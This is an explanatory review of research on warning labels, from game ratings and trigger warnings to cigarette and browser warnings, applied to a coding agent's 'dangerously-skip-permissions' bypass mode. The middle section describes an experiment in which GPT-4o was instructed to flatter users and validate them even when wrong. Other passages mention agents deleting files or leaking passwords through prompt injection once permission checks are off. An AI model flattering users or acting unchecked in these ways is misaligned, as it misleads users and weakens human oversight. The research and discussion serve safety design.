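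Decock and Van Looy expected the skull to have at least as much influence as the official symbols. But participants overall chose it less often than the violence symbol, and not reliably more often than no label, so the more alarming label was not more attractive. Players also learn something specific about the game from the violence symbol, while a skull only suggests that it is extreme. The word "dangerously" is similarly vague.

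The two experiments' results may differ because participants saw the labels under different conditions. Gosselt's pupils rated each cover once, after looking at it for ten seconds. Decock and Van Looy's participants repeatedly compared the same six pictures, and versions of a picture differed only in the symbol in the corner. A label can only attract people who notice it, and comparing versions side by side makes it hard to miss.

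### Warnings that people click past

Recent headlines about warnings that backfire are mostly about upsetting material online. Instagram, for example, covers some graphic photographs with a blur and a warning. Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022), in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, found that 80 to 85 percent of people wanted or chose to uncover such an image. People with more severe symptoms of depression and similar conditions, whom the warnings ought to protect, were no more likely to leave the image covered.

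People might uncover a single screened image just to see what a researcher has hidden. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) therefore showed people a series of negative images covered by screens, mixed in with neutral and pleasant images. Most people uncovered the first screened image, and many went on to uncover more.

In a diary study published in 2025, 261 people aged 17 to 25 recorded each day for a week whether they had seen any trigger warnings (notices that something may be distressing) on social media, and whether they had looked at the material anyway. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reports that nearly 90 percent of those who saw a warning still viewed the content. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) adds that only about half the participants saw a warning, and that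 those who did saw about four on average. About 11 percent of them always avoided the material and more than a third always looked, so the figure of nearly 90 percent seems to include everyone who looked at least some of the time.

More than half of the people asked why they looked said it was mainly out of curiosity. Victoria Bridgland, who led the study, said that trigger warnings "seem to foster a 'forbidden fruit' effect for many people". She suggested that a vague warning, sometimes only the letters "TW", leaves a gap in people's knowledge that they want to fill.

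These percentages show that the warnings failed to deter most people, but not that they attracted anyone. Curiosity may well have played a part, but to tell whether the warnings attracted people, we would need to know how many would have done the same under a neutral label, such as a blur with the note "Tap to load". The same comparison is needed to interpret the share of users who switch on a bypass mode.

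A screen's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Without a screen, everyone who scrolled past would have seen the photograph, so a screen that 85 out of 100 people remove has kept 15 from seeing it, even if all 85 were curious. The blur and the extra tap may explain that whole reduction, without any effect from the words. The diary study had no comparison of either kind, since it recorded only what people did after a warning and not how often they looked at similar posts without one.

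Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies, five of which measured whether people avoided the material. Across those five, people viewed it at about the same rate with or without a warning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet describe the findings as mixed, with warnings either having no effect or increasing viewing in specific circumstances. The university's press release, *Trigger warnings generating 'pandora effect'* (Flinders University, 2023), says that warnings are more likely to be increasing views, which the average doesn't support.

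In some exceptions, warnings do seem to have attracted people. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports that in one of the 12 studies, people choosing between articles with and without trigger warnings picked the ones with warnings more often. Bridgland's doctoral thesis, *Is forewarned forearmed?* (2021), also reports that people seemed more eager to view distressing material when it carried a trigger warning than when it carried a neutral message. She calls this preliminary support for a forbidden-fruit effect.

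Finding no difference between people who saw a warning and people who didn't can also be hard to interpret when nearly everyone looks. If 95 percent of people view something without a warning, a warning can add at most five percentage points. PsyPost's *Study finds trigger warnings may not benefit those they intend to help* reports that in an experiment Bridgland and Takarangi designed to measure avoidance, so few people avoided the material that more research may be necessary.

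Asking people how a warning would affect them does not reliably show how it will. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48 percent of students believed that a warning would lead them to avoid material, 30 percent that it would make no difference, and 22 percent that it would draw them in. More of them, 71 percent, predicted that other people would avoid it. The experiments found much less avoidance than the students predicted. A survey asking developers whether the word "dangerously" puts them off could be equally misleading.

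Trigger warnings also differ from the other labels in that they warn of an unpleasant emotional reaction, while the warnings that Bushman and Stack tested mention broader harms or just advise discretion (Gainsburg and Earl, 2018). "Dangerously" suggests that something may go wrong later, to the user's files or to someone else's, rather than that anyone will feel upset, and nobody can satisfy their curiosity about that with a quick look.

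### Where attraction appears

The experiments that found attraction have several things in common, though no single experiment has varied them all. The product usually had some appeal before anyone labelled it. Violence sells films and games, and a label that mentions it may help people find what they like. Decock and Van Looy call this "promising fruit". This doesn't fully explain the attraction, because people who saw Bushman's information labels also learned that a film was violent, but the labels did not raise their interest. Still, there is little evidence that warnings create desire where there was none. A bypass mode is appealing even without a warning because the work gets done without interruptions.

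The label was also conspicuous, and people had little other information. In prominence, a command-line option is closer to Bushman's bold capitals than to Gosselt's small symbols. In `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, the danger word comes first and takes up much of the name. But a developer who has watched a colleague use the mode, or has answered forty prompts that afternoon, knows much more about it than someone who has only read its name. The label should matter less to that developer, whether it attracts or deters.

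Age and personality seem to matter, but not consistently. Attraction was stronger in boys and young men than in girls and women, and in people prone to reactance, yet Gosselt and colleagues found no attraction even among pupils who scored high on reactance and sensation seeking. If the word "dangerously" attracts anyone, it is most likely to attract young men who dislike advice. Some users of coding agents certainly fit that description, but it is unknown how many do or how much the word influences them.

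Finally, the participants usually risked nothing by giving in. They rated a film they would never see, picked a game they would not have to pay for, or tapped on a photograph. Switching on a bypass mode is just as easy, but it could have more serious consequences, and a user who believes that has a reason to hold back. Bushman's students also had a reason to hold back, because they had to eat the cheese they picked, and the warning led them to choose one with less fat.

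## When do warnings put people off?

Warnings on e-cigarettes, sugary drinks and cigarettes usually make people less inclined to use those products, but in Bushman and Stack's research, warnings on violent films made people more eager to watch them. The effects are mostly small, and they tend to be smaller on behavior than on intentions. Warnings on AI systems have been studied for much less time.

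### E-cigarettes and sugary drinks

*Effectiveness of Text-Only E-Cigarette Warnings* (Jang, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 22,549 participants. The warnings had no pictures, so they resemble the name of a command-line option more closely than the photographs on cigarette packs do. The comparison groups saw either no warning or an unrelated notice, such as a request not to litter.

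In a meta-analysis of e-cigarette warnings, people who saw a warning had slightly weaker intentions to vape (d = −0.14) and stronger intentions to quit (d = 0.34). The effect on vaping intentions could be close to zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.27 to −0.01). Ratings of the warnings' effect were far higher than the comparison group's ratings (d = 0.95), so a warning can impress people much more than it changes their plans. The meta-analysis did not cover behaviour, but it gives no sign of a forbidden-fruit effect on average. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* adds that the researchers found no harmful side effects, such as encouraging people to smoke instead.

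Research on sugary drink warnings does measure behaviour. *Sugary drink warnings* (Grummon and Hall, 2020) combined 23 experiments with 16,241 participants. Warnings lowered people's intentions to buy or drink sugary drinks (d = −0.30) and how often they picked them in imaginary shopping tasks (d = −0.32). In the four experiments where people made a real choice, the effect was about half as large (d = −0.17).

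A standard formula converts these numbers into shares of shoppers:

log of the odds ratio = d × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × d

If 50 of every 100 shoppers would pick a sugary drink without a warning, a warning would deter 14 of them based on the effect for imaginary choices (−0.32), and 8 based on the effect for real choices (−0.17). The two effects come from different experiments, so differences in the warnings or the participants may explain part of the gap. But the gap is consistent with the earlier finding that students overestimated how much trigger warnings would deter them.

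Even the experiments with real choices did not take place in an actual shop. They all showed people the warnings in a single session, so they can't show whether the effect would last for someone who saw the same warning every day.

### Attempts to quit smoking

Smokers see the same warnings every day. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) followed 2,149 smokers for four weeks. The smokers brought in about a week's supply of cigarettes at a time, and the researchers stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers got a picture of a health problem with a text warning, covering the top half of the front and back. The others got one of the standard American text warnings on the side of the pack.

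Of the smokers whose warnings had pictures, 40 percent stopped smoking for at least a day because they were trying to quit, compared with 34 percent of those whose warnings had only text. At the end of the study, 5.7 percent of the picture group and 3.8 percent of the text group said they had not smoked for a week. These figures are self-reported, but they concern behaviour in smokers' ordinary lives.

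Everyone in the trial had some kind of warning, so the six-point difference is the advantage of a large, graphic warning over a small, familiar one. It doesn't show how well the familiar warning worked compared with no warning. The two warnings also differed in picture, size, position and wording, and any of these could have contributed to the difference.

A later trial, *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* (Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), included a group that was shown no warnings. The researchers sent online surveys to 1,029 adults who smoked small cigars for three weeks. One group regularly saw an invented brand's package with graphic warnings, another saw it with the existing text warnings, and the third saw no package. At the end, intention to quit on a four-point scale was 2.9 with graphic warnings, 2.5 with text warnings and 2.6 with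 no package.

The graphic warnings clearly strengthened intentions, but the results for behaviour were mixed. At the end of the study, about 40 percent of the graphic group reported a recent attempt to quit, against roughly 30 percent of each other group. However, more of the graphic group had been trying to quit at the start, and the increase in attempts was not reliably larger than in the group that saw no warnings. People in the graphic group did more often stop themselves from having a cigar.

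In the cigar trial, the text warnings did no better than no warning. Text can deter people, though, as the e-cigarette warnings did. The cigar smokers had seen warnings on most of the packages they came across in the month before the trial, so seeing them again may have added little. A developer who has read `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in dozens of tutorials and forum posts is in a similar position.

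Even vivid warnings may not change the behaviour of people who have already made up their minds. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) studied 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, they bought cigarettes in their usual packs, in plain packs, or in packs with Australian photographs of conditions such as gangrene and throat cancer. Smokers who got the photographs thought about quitting more often and enjoyed their cigarettes less. But they cut down by 2.2 cigarettes a day, compared with 2.0 for smokers with the usual packs, and about 5 percent of each group had quit for a month. The trial was too small to detect a difference in quitting like the one Brewer and colleagues found, so it doesn't contradict their result.

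A warning may also work better where people can see it as they use the product. In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures* (Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), 100 young adults smoked a waterpipe in two sessions, one with a warning on the device and one without. The researchers report that the warnings changed how people smoked and reduced their exposure to toxic substances. Seth Noar, one of Jang's co-authors, points out that e-cigarette users often throw away the packaging that carries the warning. The word "dangerously" is well placed in this respect because it is part of the command.

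### Does anger cancel the benefit?

Brewer's trial also tested whether reactance makes warnings backfire. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2017), in *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk*, asked the smokers how scared, regretful, on edge, disgusted and sad their warning made them feel. To measure reactance, they asked whether the smokers agreed that the warning was annoying, that it was trying to manipulate them, and that the health effect it described was "overblown".

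The pictures increased both the unpleasant feelings and the reactance, which had opposite relationships with the intention to quit. The researchers multiplied the effect of the pictures on each reaction by the link between that reaction and the intention:

through fear and other unpleasant feelings: 0.40 × 0.41 ≈ +0.16

through reactance: 0.25 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.04

These coefficients are standardised, so they can be compared directly. Including smaller effects through people's beliefs about risk, the totals are about +0.18 for unpleasant feelings and −0.05 for reactance. Reactance therefore cancelled a little more than a quarter of what the unpleasant feelings added, and smokers with picture warnings still ended the trial more intent on quitting than those with text warnings.

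The loss of 0.05 is close to the rough estimate for forceful wording based on Li and Shi's averages. It has the same weakness, since some smokers may have called the warning overblown because they didn't want to quit.

In the survey by Cho and colleagues, by contrast, angrier smokers were more likely to try to quit. But its measure of reactance covered only anger and irritation, while Hall and colleagues also counted disbelief and a sense of manipulation. A smoker can be irritated by a warning because it is true, but one who thinks it exaggerates has a reason to ignore it. If the same applies to coding agents, a developer who calls the word "dangerously" melodramatic is more worrying than one who merely finds it annoying to type.

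Reactance may matter more when an AI system itself tells people what not to do. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine wanting to do something inadvisable, such as eating a large pizza or watering plants with a hosepipe. A chatbot then bluntly told them not to, politely suggested something else, or hesitated and corrected itself as though it had let its real opinion slip. The blunt version produced more reactance and weaker intentions to follow the advice than the polite one, but people found the polite one dull. Every participant got advice, so the experiment can't show whether blunt advice was worse than none.

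### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

A sycophantic AI system agrees with its users and flatters them even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments found that talking to one makes people less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Legislators have considered requiring warning labels, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels help.

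The researchers recruited people online who had been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, which included excluding someone and getting involved in somebody else's business. Each person discussed their dispute over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The final analysis covered 2,610 people.

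Everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot. The groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the conversation throughout. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw this sycophancy warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

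Afterwards, people rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right. They also said how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. This table shows the effect (d) of the two explicit warnings on these answers, compared with no banner.

| What people rated | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning plus harms |
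|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How likely they were to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Whether they had been in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less. A typical person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot's morals less than about 57 percent of those who saw no banner did (d = −0.18).

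The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The estimated effects on whether people felt they had been in the right are not much smaller than some of those on trust, and their confidence intervals reach −0.19 and −0.20. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, so the results don't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The evidence is clearer for the intention to repair the conflict, at least for the longer warning, which could have increased it by 0.09 at most. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised.

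Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons the warnings didn't do more. People felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one, and the flattery may work through those feelings. They may also have accepted that a chatbot can mislead others while doubting that it was misleading them. Or the warning may have made them think they understood the system well enough to correct for its bias, which could make them rely on it more. The researchers also cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju, in which warnings failed to stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

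The most relevant result is probably the one on whether people intended to use the chatbot again, because a developer who reads the word "dangerously" is also deciding whether to use something. Both explicit warnings lowered that intention, which is mild evidence that a label can deter people from using an AI system, although the result only covers what people said they would do.

The results for influence are more relevant to what happens after the developer switches the mode on. A label might persuade someone that an unsupervised agent is risky without making them check its work more carefully. They might even feel that they have taken the risk into account by reading the warning.

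### A specific harm that people believe in

Warnings seem to deter more people when they describe what could go wrong. In the sugary-drink experiments, health warnings such as "Beverages with added sugar contribute to obesity" reduced imaginary purchases about twice as much as statements like "High in sugar" (d = −0.35 against −0.18), but only two experiments tested the second kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Jang and colleagues found that warnings about damage to health strengthened intentions to quit vaping by 0.17 more than warnings about addiction did, though intentions to vape were about the same after either warning. According to the review *Health warnings for electronic cigarette packaging*, young people found vague wording less credible and took it to mean the risk was lower.

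Naming a consequence doesn't always help, however. The longer banner on the flattering chatbot mentioned harm to relationships and well-being but worked no better than the shorter one. Perhaps "well-being" was still too general, or people didn't believe that one conversation could affect it.

By this standard, "dangerously" is a weak warning, even less specific than "High in sugar". The rest of the name, `skip-permissions`, describes what the option removes but not the harm that might result, such as a deleted folder or a stolen password.

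Whether developers believe the warning will also depend on their experience. Every session gives them what looks like evidence about the danger, so a long run without damage may make the warning seem exaggerated, even though it is weak evidence about a rare disaster. Smokers can't easily judge a cancer warning this way from one year of smoking.

### An easy alternative

People also need an alternative they feel able to choose. In *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers' Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings*, Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013) showed 3,297 smokers a cigarette pack with one of three increasingly intense warnings. The warnings strengthened the intention to quit among smokers who felt relatively able to quit and weakened it among those who didn't. The weakened intention is one of the few results in this research that resembles a boomerang effect.

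Having an easy alternative doesn't seem to fully explain how well warnings work. Someone buying a drink can usually choose water instead, just as Bushman's students could choose light cream cheese, while quitting smoking is much harder. Yet the effects of warnings on drinks and cigarettes were similar. The odds ratio for attempts to quit in Brewer's trial, 1.29, converts to a d of about 0.14, close to the 0.17 for real choices of drinks. The comparison is rough, because the cigarette trial compared strong warnings with weak ones, and trying to quit for a day is easier than quitting.

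This condition holds better for many developers than for smokers. A Claude Code user who is worried by the danger label can stay in auto mode, and a Codex user can turn off the prompts but keep the sandbox. The label should have less effect on someone whose automated checks keep blocking a command the job needs, or whose employer has disabled auto mode. If the only alternatives are approving every command or spending an afternoon building a container, the developer may decide the danger is tolerable.

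### A risk that applies to oneself

Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion that people didn't apply the warning to themselves seems plausible, but research on cigarettes gives some reason to doubt it. Noar, Rohde and colleagues (2020) combined 57 samples, totalling 42,854 people, in *Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs*. Compared with text, pictures made people think about the risks much more (d = 1.27) and provoked more fear and similar feelings (d = 0.60), but barely changed how likely people thought harm was (d = 0.03). In Brewer's trial, the pictures also left smokers' estimates of their own risk unchanged, yet they increased attempts to quit.

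A warning can therefore work without raising people's estimate of their risk. It may be enough to remind them of a risk they already believe they face. Before seeing the new labels, the smokers in that trial rated their chance of serious illness at 3.3 on average, where 3 meant moderate and 4 meant high. The people talking to the flattering chatbot may have had no such belief for the banner to remind them of.

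Many developers probably don't think the danger applies to them either. They may assume that prompt injection happens to people who download suspicious projects, or that they would notice an agent going wrong. Some have good reason to feel safe, for example because they follow Anthropic's advice and run the agent in a container, while smokers have no equivalent way to make a cigarette safe.

The damage may also affect other people, such as colleagues who share the repository or customers whose data the agent can reach. Claude Code's first-use dialog partly addresses this by asking users to accept responsibility, but they can do so without expecting an accident.

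The word "dangerously" in an option's name may work as a reminder. Noar and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day could see the warning on the pack 7,300 times a year. A developer who types the option's full name is also reminded each time, though one adverb is unlikely to provoke as much fear or thought as a photograph of diseased lungs.

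## How do people respond to security warnings on computers?

Most of the experiments on consumer products measured what people wanted or intended, or what they chose in a single session. Web browsers provide better evidence about behaviour, because their makers can record how people respond to millions of real warnings.

Clicking through a browser warning resembles using a safety override in some ways. The warning blocks something the user wants to do, such as read a web page, and a click or two removes it. A user who clicks through gives up some protection to get on with the task, as a developer does by turning off an agent's permission prompts.

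A browser warning interrupts someone who was thinking about something else, whereas a developer has to seek out a bypass mode and usually wants it before reading the word "dangerously". A browser warning is therefore more like a single permission prompt, and a bypass mode is more like a setting that turns off every browser warning.

People may be harder to deter from something they have already chosen. *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020) tested warnings that told people the phone PIN they had just picked was a common one. In one version of the experiment, 19 of the 28 people who saw the warning (68 percent) kept their PIN, even though the button for choosing a new one was in bold. With only 28 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 49 to 82 percent. By comparison, the paper estimates that about 30 percent of people proceed past browser warnings about insecure connections.

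A danger label also doesn't interrupt anyone, since it is only part of a name. In an experiment that *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites, 79 percent of people heeded warnings that interrupted them, and 13 percent heeded warnings that didn't. Partly for this reason, Google recently changed Chrome to ask for permission before making an unencrypted connection. For years the browser marked unencrypted pages "Not Secure", but people can miss that badge, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026). The word "dangerously" has both weaknesses to a lesser degree, because the user has to type or paste it before anything happens.

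### Twenty-five million warnings

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to 25,405,944 warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. The data came from users who had agreed to share statistics with the browsers' makers.

The warnings were of three types. A malware warning appears when a site is on a list of sites that spread malicious software, and a phishing warning appears when a site is on a list of sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Both are almost always correct. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has set up the server badly.

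This table shows the click-through rate for each type, the share of warnings that users dismissed in order to go on.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. This surprised security researchers, who had seen people ignore warnings much more often in the laboratory. In one 2009 experiment, between 55 and 100 percent of participants clicked through SSL warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated it, more than 40 percent of participants said that being in the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. These laboratory experiments probably made warnings look less effective than they are, while surveys and imaginary shopping trips tend to overstate their effect.

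The Firefox figure for SSL warnings is the least certain in the table. It is based on only 10,976 warnings, all seen by people testing unreleased versions of the browser, while Chrome's is based on 16.7 million.

Users clicked through Chrome's malware warning at more than three times the rate of Firefox's. Chrome's link read "Proceed at your own risk" and Firefox's read "Ignore this warning", but the wording may have had nothing to do with the difference. If a respectable news site carried an advertisement from a listed address, Chrome put a warning in front of the whole site, while Firefox blocked the advertisement without a warning. Chrome users therefore saw more warnings that they had some reason to doubt.

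### Why did people ignore Chrome's SSL warning?

Akhawe and Felt considered five possible reasons for the 37-point gap between the two SSL warnings. The most obvious were effort and appearance. Firefox users had to click three times to get past the warning, while Chrome users had to click once. The Firefox warning also had a picture of a policeman.

Some of the gap may come from the way the browsers worked. A fifth of Chrome's SSL warnings offered no way past, because they protected sensitive sites such as PayPal, and Akhawe and Felt left these out. In Firefox the share was 1 percent. If Chrome had let people past these warnings but nobody had gone, its click-through rate would have been:

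70.2% × 0.8 ≈ 56%

Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, and Chrome did not. Suppose two sites have faulty certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity. A user leaves the first site when the warning appears, but clicks through to the second and visits it nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50 percent, while Chrome shows ten and records 90 percent for the same behavior. Repeated warnings could also have made Chrome users pay less attention.

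Finally, different people may use the two browsers. Akhawe and Felt thought this could explain only a few percentage points of the gap, because the gaps for malware and phishing warnings were much smaller. They did find signs that technically skilled people ignore some warnings more often.

In August 2013, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested whether the appearance of Chrome's SSL warning affected how people responded to it. They randomly assigned some Chrome users to one of seven versions of the warning, including three copies of the Firefox warning, and recorded 130,754 responses (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014).

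| Version of the warning | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| The same copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| The same copy in Google's colours and style | 55.8% |

Copying Firefox's warning into Chrome reduced the click-through rate by 12 points, to 56.1 percent. The real Firefox warning also ended with a pop-up dialog, where about 15 percent of people turned back. Adding that dialog to Chrome might have removed another 8 points (15 percent of 56.1), so the design as a whole explains 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

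Most of the individual changes had very little effect. No picture changed the rate by more than 1.4 points, not even the drawings of staring eyes, which the researchers had expected to make people behave more responsibly. A simple extra click also did little. In the Firefox copies, people first clicked "I Understand the Risks" and then a button to continue, and 98 percent of those who took the first step also took the second. Firefox's pop-up stopped more people, perhaps because it was more complicated and included details of the error.

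### Promoting the safe choice

The copy of Firefox's warning changed the text, layout and default button together. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested text and design separately in a field experiment on users of early versions of Chrome in summer 2014.

The old warning had the title "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a paragraph about certificates and credentials. The new one was shorter and less technical. It had the title "Your connection is not private" and mentioned attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The researchers also made the safe choice a bright blue button. To continue to the site, people had to click a plain grey link called "Advanced", which revealed another link to the site. Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, which means using the look of a page to promote one option,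 even to people who don't read the text.

People heeded 30.9 percent of the warnings that had the old text and the old design. Changing only the text raised this to 32.1 percent, and changing both the text and the design raised it to 58.3 percent.

Changing the words therefore added 1.2 points, while changing the design added 26. If each warning is treated as an independent observation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the words is about −1 to +3 points. The version with the new text and old design also had a slightly larger button to proceed, which may have cancelled a small benefit of the text.

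Giving the new design a yellow background didn't help either. The researchers expected yellow to signal danger better than grey, but adherence was five points lower.

After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the lasting improvement suggests that people were not just reacting to a new design.

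It is less clear whether the design persuaded anyone. Some people may not have realised that a link to the site was hidden under "Advanced". The earlier finding about extra clicks doesn't rule this out, because a button called "I Understand the Risks" is much more obviously a way forward than "Advanced". Felt and colleagues checked Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who couldn't find the link and found none, but they couldn't count users who gave up or switched browsers.

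The warnings also deterred people without informing them. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the text of each warning and asked what might happen if someone ignored it while checking email. People could answer that a hacker might read the email, which was correct, or that the computer might get malware. Only 37.7 percent answered correctly with Chrome's old text, and 49.2 percent with the new one, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored a warning on a bank's website. Of those who read the new text, 65 percent picked "All of the above", which included documents on the user's own computer, and 18 percent picked only bank statements.

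So a drop in the use of a bypass mode wouldn't show that people had understood the danger. Claude Code's permission prompts are already somewhat like the new Chrome warning, since one of the answers switches to auto mode and none turns on the bypass mode. If developers stay in auto mode, the options in the prompts may be a bigger reason than the word "dangerously".

### Getting used to a warning

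People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation over a longer period, first by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.

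To test behaviour, the researchers then secretly built an app store. Each weekday for three weeks, students visited it and chose three apps to install on their own phones and review. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw almost five warnings a day.

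Among students whose warning always looked the same, the share who refused a risky app fell from 87 to 55 percent. It fell from 87 to 76 percent among the other students, whose warning kept changing its appearance, for example by using a different colour or flipping over on the screen.

The statistical model in the study shows how a tiny loss can add up. Leaving out the overnight recovery, the odds that a student refused a risky app after seeing n identical warnings were:

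odds of refusing = e^(2.08 − 0.027n)

The odds start at about 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. Each warning reduces the odds by less than 3 percent, but after 71 warnings, roughly the number a student saw in three weeks, they are about 1.2 to 1, or 54 percent.

Lost attention may explain only part of the decline. The apps were harmless, so students who broke the rule came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. They also needed three apps a day to finish the task. But warnings that changed their appearance worked better while listing the same risks, so at least some of the decline must have come from seeing the same warning too often.

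The browser data fits this explanation. In Akhawe and Felt's study, the most common SSL error in Chrome came from certificates issued by an organisation the browser didn't recognise. People decided faster on these warnings than on warnings about expired certificates, and clicked through more of them (81.8 percent compared with 57.4 percent). This could be habituation, but an expired certificate may also be more surprising, because it often appears on a site that worked before.

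Habituation probably weakens a danger label too, since `--dangerously-skip-permissions` looks the same every time. But a developer makes the main decision only once, and only the first few readings of the name can influence it. Habituation is a bigger problem with permission prompts because they keep appearing, and people who tire of them may start approving without reading. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), people who get used to ignoring security warnings in one context may do the same in a similar one. If that applies to coding agents, someone who has just approved forty prompts may take "dangerously" less seriously than someone who has seen none.

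Google tries to make warnings rare. Chrome's new permission request for unencrypted sites normally appears once per site, because the browser remembers the answer for 15 days and restarts that period at each visit, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*. Before the launch, Thompson, Acer and colleagues reported in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that the median user in a trial saw less than one of these requests a week. Google's early figures from the full release are even lower, with almost 95 percent of desktop users seeing none in a given week and less than 1 percent seeing three or more, as Pogorelec reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). These figures don't measure how many people click through. A coding agent in Manual mode can show more prompts during one short task than nearly all of these desktop users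 see in a week.

### False alarms

People also stop believing a warning that seems to be wrong. SSL warnings are particularly prone to false alarms because so many come from badly configured servers. Ignoring them is often harmless, and even when it isn't, the user may never find out. Suppose one SSL warning in 100 were a real attack. Someone who ignored 50 of them would still have a 61 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of never meeting an attack, and would have seen 50 warnings that seemed to mean nothing.

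People can mistake a correct warning for a false alarm when they know the site. In *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014), Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues analysed 3.9 million of Chrome's malware warnings, which are almost always correct. People clicked through 13.1 percent of the warnings about sites they had never visited, and 25.4 percent of those about sites in their browsing history. The researchers then asked 870 people how they would react to a malware warning on YouTube and on an unknown blog. In the basic version of the survey, 37 percent said they would go on to YouTube and 3 percent to the blog. One participant said they used YouTube a lot and "have never gotten any malware". But attackers sometimes take over reputable sites, so a site that was safe in the past may not be safe now.

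What other people say about a warning may also affect whether users heed it. In February 2013, problems at advertising companies twice caused malware warnings on popular websites. On 4 February, one of the companies called the warning a "false alarm" and news sites repeated this. Users clicked through 15 percent of that day's warnings. Five days later, journalists and people on social media urged everyone to heed the warnings, and users clicked through 8 percent. Almuhimedi and colleagues call this anecdotal, and two days can't prove much, especially since the click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 7 to 37 percent within a year for reasons they couldn't fully explain.

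The word "dangerously" in a command might act as a false alarm for developers who run it inside a well-isolated container, as Anthropic recommends. The risk there is much smaller than on an unprotected laptop, but the command has the same name. These developers repeatedly see the word where it overstates the danger, so they could take it less seriously when they are tempted to run the command elsewhere. Tutorials and colleagues that present the option as routine could have a similar effect to the news reports of 4 February.

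### Did any of these warnings attract people?

Nothing in the browser data shows that a warning made people more likely to visit a site. Almost everyone who sees one has just clicked a link or typed an address, and would otherwise have gone on to the page. Even Chrome's old SSL warning, with a click-through rate of 70.2 percent, turned back about 30 people in every 100. Some of this deterrent effect comes from the interruption rather than the wording.

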